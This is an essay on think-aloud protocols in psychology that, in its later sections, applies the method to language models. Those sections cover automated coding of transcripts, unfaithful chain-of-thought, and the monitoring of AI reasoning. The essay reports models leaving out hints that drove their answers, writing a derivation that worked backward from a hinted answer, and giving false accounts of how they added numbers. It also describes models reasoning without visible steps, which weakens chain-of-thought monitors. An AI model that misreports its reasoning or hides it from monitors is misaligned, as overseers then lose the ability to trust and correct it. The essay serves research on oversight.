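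However, an average near zero can conceal effects that cancel out. Russo and colleagues also found no significant effect on accuracy when they combined their four tasks, although accuracy had risen on one and fallen on another. Testing whether talking alters a particular task therefore still requires a silent control group, as they recommended. Ericsson and Simon (1998) wrote in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that nobody had found a change in the sequence of thoughts when people received proper instructions. Strictly, the gambles result doesn't contradict this, because it concerns accuracy rather than the sequence of thoughts, but it is hard to see how people could get so many more answers right while thinking in the same way.

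### Completeness

Ericsson and Simon never claimed that protocols were complete. People may not have heeded a step, or may have heeded it but been too busy to mention it. If they report afterwards, they may have forgotten it.

Both sides of the insight dispute have cited a 1937 study by Helen Durkin, whose subjects thought aloud while solving puzzles. Ericsson and Simon quote her conclusion that a sudden insight "can always be found to have developed gradually" from what came before. Schooler and colleagues quote her observation that people usually fell silent just before an insight. The two findings are compatible, because a protocol can include the ideas that led up to an insight but contain no speech from the moment it happened.

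Reber and Kotovsky's *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving* (1997) presents a harder case for the model. In their puzzle, five balls start in five boxes on a computer screen, and the goal is to get them all out. The rightmost ball can always move. Any other ball can move only if the ball immediately to its right is in its box and all those further right are out. The computer shows which boxes are open but doesn't state the rule.

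The puzzle has only 32 states, arranged in a single line, so at nearly every point one move leads toward the goal and the other leads back. It is hard because some correct moves look like mistakes. After six moves along the shortest route, only one ball is still in its box, but the goal is 15 moves away, and the next five moves put three balls back in their boxes.

People improved greatly between their first and second solutions, but they couldn't say afterwards what they had learned, and they didn't show it on tests of their knowledge of the puzzle or recognize it in a list of possible strategies. Those who thought aloud gave no sign of noticing that they were learning.

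Reber and Kotovsky also gave some people an added task that took up working memory, the limited store in which people hold and process information. This task slowed the first solution of the puzzle in proportion to the task's difficulty but did not impair the second solution. Learning the puzzle therefore seems to have needed the same limited capacity that, in the model, holds what people can report. This makes it harder to argue that people could not report what they learned because they had never heeded it. It also conflicts with Ericsson and Simon's 1980 assumption that a person learning a new response must at some point have the relevant information in short-term memory, where it is open to report.

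They could still answer that people paid attention to individual moves and never formed a general rule. They had said something similar about experiments in which people learn to sort examples correctly but cannot define the category, which a person can do by remembering examples. The protocols would then contain everything people had in mind, but an analyst reading them would miss that people had learned how to solve the puzzle, the most important change between the two solutions.

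### Veridicality

Russo and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to check whether a think-aloud report is true without a second record of the same thinking. The closest thing to such a check in Ericsson and Simon's review is an experiment by William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp, in which people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using each time. The experimenters rewarded correct placements. People put 71.8 percent of the cards in the right pile but stated a suitable rule on only 48.4 percent of trials. Verplanck and Oskamp took this to mean that what people said no longer matched what they did.

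Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell repeated the experiment and found a simpler explanation. People who are only guessing pick the right pile half the time. After a correction for lucky guesses, the placements imply that people knew the answer on 43.6 percent of trials, close to the rate at which they stated a suitable rule. The researchers also compared each stated rule with the placement that followed it and found that the two disagreed on 11 of 34,408 trials.

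This is impressive, but it tests an easy kind of report. People stated a rule and then acted on it, and saying it aloud may have made them stick to it. S3's remarks about columns and carries, by contrast, concern steps with no visible result. Eye movements could help by showing whether he was looking at a column when he talked about it. Russo and colleagues recorded eye movements in all four of their tasks, but used them to make sure that people added the columns in order and to jog their memories afterwards, not to check what they said while thinking aloud.

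Russo and colleagues compared thinking aloud with retrospective reports given seconds after each problem. On Raven's matrices, people made an average of 17.7 statements while thinking aloud, but only 4.6 afterwards if they could see only their answer. They had evidently forgotten a great deal. On the addition problems, people who saw the numbers again afterwards made 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 while thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that these people were working the sum out again and reporting that. People may also have left steps out while thinking aloud, and nobody can tell without a record of the original thinking.

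### Could the model be wrong?

Ericsson and Simon called their approach "something of a bootstrap operation", because they needed the model to interpret the data that would test it. This makes the approach easy to defend against contrary evidence. If people fail to report something, a defender can say that they never heeded it. If talking changes how well they perform, a defender can say that the task called for something they wouldn't normally heed. Ericsson and Simon even recommend using such changes as a clue to how people ordinarily do the task.

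These answers are legitimate when there is separate evidence of what people heeded, but otherwise they could excuse any result. Extra memory load provides some such evidence, so the balls-and-boxes study is more troubling for the model than the stockings study. The gambles experiment is troubling for a different reason, which is that its task met the conditions under which talking should be harmless, and those conditions had been stated beforehand.

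The 1980 article also contains an untested prediction that questions should recover only information people would have reported anyway if left to talk freely. A researcher could collect think-aloud protocols from one group, then question another group who had done the same task silently. The results would count against the model if the second group accurately reported things missing from the protocols, and did so better than outsiders could guess. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged that until someone ran studies designed for the purpose, they could only speculate about what people had attended to in the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed.

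The comparison with outsiders would also be useful for protocols. Someone who had only read the DONALD + GERALD puzzle might guess that S3 would start with the two D's, but would be much less likely to guess that he would go back over column 2 or decide that G was even. If outsiders can't produce such details, common-sense theories about how people do sums are not enough to explain them.

### A defence of introspection

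Jäkel and Schreiber think that psychologists have become too cautious about verbal reports. They describe a computer scientist who wanted to interview people about their strategies for a new set of problems. An experimental psychologist advised collecting hard data, such as performance measures, instead. Jäkel and Schreiber consider this bad advice at the start of a project, when researchers don't yet know which strategies to look for and asking people is a good way to find out.

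Jäkel and Schreiber also argue that introspection, meaning the observation of one's own thinking, is part of solving hard problems. Good problem solvers examine their strategies and notice when they are stuck. Some of this appears in ordinary protocols, as when the engineering student told himself that he should have used rule 6 on only one side. But instructions that discourage people from reflecting on their thoughts are a poor way to study reflection, so Jäkel and Schreiber want researchers to ask people to reflect.

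They cite evidence that introspection improves problem solving, sometimes dramatically. Researchers who want to know how people think when left alone have to treat this improvement as reactivity, but it is the effect that researchers studying reflection are interested in. By 1998 Ericsson and Simon were also calling explanation an educational opportunity, and they cited an experiment in which students prompted to explain material to themselves understood it better than a control group.

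None of this makes the explanations accurate. A person may solve more problems because they stopped to think about their strategy, but still describe that strategy wrongly. The computer scientist could have gotten a useful list of strategies from the interviews, but would have needed protocols or a record of the moves to find out who had used which.

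## Language models as coders of protocols and as writers of their own

Waterman and Newell tried to automate protocol analysis long before Ohlsson reported that one session could take 10 to 30 hours to analyze. They also hoped that a program would be more objective than a human coder, because it would apply fixed rules instead of relying on judgment.

### Automated coding

Their program of 1971, PAS-I, took a transcript of someone solving a puzzle like DONALD + GERALD and produced a problem behavior graph. It worked in four stages:

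1. A grammar of keywords picks out the letters, digits and words that matter in the puzzle, and turns each phrase into simple statements such as "R is odd". It doesn't try to parse whole sentences.
2. The program combines statements from neighboring phrases. If one phrase gives G the value 1 and the next mentions only a 2, it concludes that G must be 1 or 2. It then groups each statement with the operator that probably produced it.
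3. It works out what incomplete remarks refer to, and infers steps that the solver never voiced.
4. It adds each completed step to the graph. If a new conclusion contradicts an earlier one, it goes back to the state before the conflict and starts a new branch.

A person still had to transcribe the tape and cut the transcript into phrases. PAS-I handled only this type of puzzle, and its grammar couldn't parse some broken sentences. Using the program to find a solver's production rules was planned but not yet done. PAS-I also had to be given the problem space in advance. Waterman and Newell noted that the grammar would not include "even" and "odd" for a solver who didn't think in those terms. The program was therefore objective in that it was consistent, but it could find only the kinds of thought its designers had specified.

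Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, returned to the idea with language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. A voice detector replaced the experimenter in prompting people to "please talk".

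A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings. A language model then translated each transcript into code that draws a search graph. Each node in the graph is the set of numbers the player has left, and each link is an operation, so "2 times 3" leads from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 4, 6. Another program checked the graph for impossible steps and sent it back for correction up to five times.

Of the 6,400 trials, 4,947 were usable. In 1,240 of the 1,453 unusable trials, people said nothing relevant to the puzzle. These trials may not be a random sample, since people could have gone quiet when their thoughts were hard to put into words.

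Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand. All seven language models they tried agreed with the human coders less than the two humans agreed with each other, though the difference was modest for the best three. The humans took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code the 50 trials. At that rate, the whole set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that made the fewest errors, coded the whole set in under two hours for $74.

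For a puzzle with a few legal moves, this removes most of the labor, although someone still has to design the coding scheme and write examples for the model to follow. Aggregation is only partly solved. For each problem, Wurgaft and colleagues overlaid different people's graphs and showed that people clustered around the same short sequences of operations far more than a random searcher would. This keeps some of the order that is lost in coding and counting. But they could overlay the graphs because they had given everyone the same problem space, and Ohlsson's difficulty was that people solving the same problem may be working in different spaces. Even in the Game of 24, the graph has no place for the remark "There has to be some multiplication here." The graphs also lack rules that would explain why a player tried one operation before another.

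People solved only 20 percent of the problems that required division, against 59 percent of the others. The graphs, unlike a list of answers, show that 47 percent of those who failed such a problem never mentioned dividing, though some may have considered it silently. Another result depends more on the coder. People who worked backward from one subgoal succeeded more often than people who set none, 65 percent of the time against 53, but this pattern was weaker or not significant when the next-best language models did the coding.

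The study also included 60 people who worked without instructions to talk. On the same problems, they were right 53 percent of the time and took 117.7 seconds on average, while those thinking aloud were right 49 percent of the time and took 125.1 seconds. The difference in time was significant, and the difference in accuracy fell just short of significance (p = .067). The same problems were hard for both groups. Russo and colleagues wanted a silent control group like this one, but it allows only results to be compared. Two groups can find the same problems hard for different reasons, and the silent group produced no graphs that could show whether these two did.

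### Models of individuals

Newell and Simon wanted a program that simulates a particular person's thinking, which a graph alone doesn't provide. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) automated a version of writing such programs for 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote small programs to predict the choices, then tried to improve on the one that predicted best. It did this once with the choices alone and once with the transcripts as well.

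The researchers scored the programs on ten choices that they had kept out of the language model's instructions. The programs written with transcripts fit these choices better on average, though only for 43 of the 72 people. This is a harder test than the one behind S3's 80 percent, but it wasn't fully independent because the researchers also used the ten choices to pick the winning program.

For 69 percent of the people, adding the transcripts led to a different type of program. In many of these cases, the program changed from one that directly compares the values of two gambles to one that first combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. Xie and colleagues conclude that what people say can reveal mechanisms that their choices alone don't. They may be right, but they don't report how often two searches on the same data produce different types of program, so some of the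 69 percent could be due to chance.

In a larger study, *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025) paired 44,038 transcripts with the speakers' choices. Language models that read the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models did. This result is less impressive if people often said which option they were leaning toward, because the language models could then predict the choice from that statement alone.

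### Coding the model's own text

Many language models also write something that looks like a protocol before they answer. This text is known as chain-of-thought, and some of it sounds very much like a person thinking aloud. "But wait, hold on" is a typical line from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose reasoning anyone can read.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, coded DeepSeek-R1's text with a scheme that Alan Schoenfeld developed from hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud about mathematics. They labeled 3,087 sentences from 38 solutions as reading, analyzing, planning, implementing, exploring or verifying, and added a label for monitoring, which covers remarks like "hold on". Given a coding guide and examples, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on about 80 percent of a test set.

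They found, for example, that implementing often follows planning, and took such patterns to show a strong alignment with human behavior. But they coded no student protocols for comparison. Textbook solutions also state a step before carrying it out, so the pattern can appear in text that isn't a record of thinking.

The scheme can be useful without any claim about thought. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses an eight-category version to check whether a method for shortening a model's reasoning changes the mix of steps in it. The text got shorter, but the shares of planning, exploring and verifying stayed about the same. In education, *THiNK* (2025) uses the think-aloud protocol to assess how language models revise flawed math problems.

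*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives a reason to be careful when comparing a model's reasoning with a person's. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about sentences that people also find hard, such as those that are easy to misread at first. But it also wrote about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning for many of the control sentences, which had no such difficulty.

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, directly compared model text with real protocols. They took 630 remarks by ten students working on chemistry problems and asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and continue from each one. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model laid out a full solution relating glucose to hydrogen. Its continuations were wordier than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before, and giving it more information about the problem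 made this worse. It also predicted that the students would get 69 to 83 percent of their next steps right, depending on how much information it had, but they got only about 36 percent right.

This test measured how well a model imitates a student, so it provides little evidence about how the model solves its own problems. It does show that a model can write fluent think-aloud text without the limits that make human protocols disjointed. Ericsson and Simon's theory relies on those limits. They used an account of short-term memory to determine what a person can report, and no comparable account exists for a language model's text.

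### Text that feeds back

In Ericsson and Simon's model, speech is a by-product of thinking, so a person who thinks aloud should go through the same steps as one who stays silent. A language model, by contrast, takes everything it has written so far as input for the next word. As Andresen explains in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, once the model has written step one, it can use that step to compute step two. Its chain-of-thought may therefore be less like the engineering student's voice than like the blackboard, where the experimenter wrote each new expression and the student worked from it. Psychologists try to avoid reactivity, the effect of verbalizing on the thinking itself, but that effect is the reason for having a chain-of-thought.

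This makes the text better evidence in one respect. If a model can't solve a problem without writing, the writing must contribute to the answer, whereas a person's muttering may not. But the model may not have used each sentence the way a reader would. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. A model might write that the long side is 16, then use the correct value, 13, to get a perimeter of 30. A reader following the written steps would get 33, so the model must have made the correction outside the text.

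Researchers can also change a sentence in a model's reasoning and run the model again from there, which they can't do with a person. Nobody could remove the carry from S3's memory at phrase 7 to see whether he would still call R odd. Barez and colleagues consider a statement irrelevant to the answer if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the answer. This seems slightly too strict, because a model might have used the original statement and then corrected the altered one. Still, the test is more direct than any available to Newell and Simon.

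Unlike S3, a language model can be rewarded thousands of times in training for sounding sensible. S3 may have tried to sound sensible for the tape recorder, but he had no such training. This training may make a model's text read better but also make it less reliable as evidence of its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises companies, other things being equal, not to train chains-of-thought to "look nice".

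### Hints and sums

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues that tested whether models mention a hint that changes their answer. The researchers put an answer into the question, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose that answer, though they would often have picked another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Other researchers have cautioned that tests like this can exaggerate how often models leave out what influenced their answers.

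The model's failure to mention the hint resembles the failure of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers to mention position, but it is in some ways harder to excuse. No single shopper could have noticed the effect of position, whereas the hint was stated plainly in the text the model had just processed. A person who had read and used the hint would normally be able to say so.

Barez and colleagues report another case, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended at 4. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had started from 4 and worked backward to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead there. So the text was wrong about the direction of the reasoning as well as incomplete. Duncker's rule that a protocol is fairly reliable about what it contains would have misled anyone who applied it here.

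Anthropic's researchers used the same kind of tracing in 2025 to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found a mixture of calculation and something like a lookup table, with one part of the model handling "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1. This closely matches Nisbett and Wilson's claim, because anyone who had been to school would give the same explanation, and an outsider who knew nothing about the model could have guessed it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws the parallel explicitly and compares models' explanations to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false reasons for what they did.

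However, in the addition case, the model gave its explanation afterwards, when asked. Ericsson and Simon would have expected people to do no better at explaining a sum they knew by heart. The result is strong evidence against relying on a model's later account of how it did something, but it doesn't show that the steps a model writes during a long calculation are false. The trigonometry case is stronger evidence against trusting chain-of-thought, because there the model's working was the false account.

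### Evidence or explanation

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading chains-of-thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They say this method will miss some misbehavior, as every other known method of oversight does, and may not keep working. Tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* support the recommendation. Monitors that read the chain-of-thought did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

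Others object to treating the text as a record of thought at all. One is the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whom Marcus (2026) cites in *Red Alert* on the imperfection of this kind of monitoring. Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for a faithful explanation, which must identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer. They reviewed 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and estimated that 21.7 percent relied on it as an account of what the model was doing. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. These figures are rough because a language model classified the papers.

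The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chain-of-thought for monitoring. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment needs a correct explanation that leaves out nothing important. For monitoring, the text only has to be informative often enough to catch problems that would otherwise be missed. If a model's reasoning contains a plan to cheat, that is a good reason to investigate, but a clean transcript is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

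### Reasoning without writing

The monitoring case is strongest for problems that a model can't solve without writing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported that there are fewer of these. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models had managed problems worth about 6 minutes. (The minutes measure how hard the problems are, and not how long the model took.)

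AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider weakening of the properties that make models monitorable. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated. Astra's text may contain the important steps in solving a 40-minute problem, but one can no longer assume so without separate evidence.

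OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the change. The better a model predicts text after its initial training, the better it reasons without a chain-of-thought, and some changes to its architecture also improve this ability. Ericsson and Simon's premise that well-practiced skills leave only their results in short-term memory is a loose human parallel, since in both cases the protocol records less of the reasoning as the solver improves.

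OpenAI also found that a model can gain more control over what its chain-of-thought contains through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successes, and through training on text written by other models. It calls these measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. The company's position is awkward because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, its chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

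Training may reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They tried this on three models whose chains-of-thought earlier training had made harder to monitor, and all three improved. This should help a monitor predict what a model is about to do. It is less clear that it would help explain how the model reached its answer, since the invented trigonometry derivation also led to the answer the model gave.
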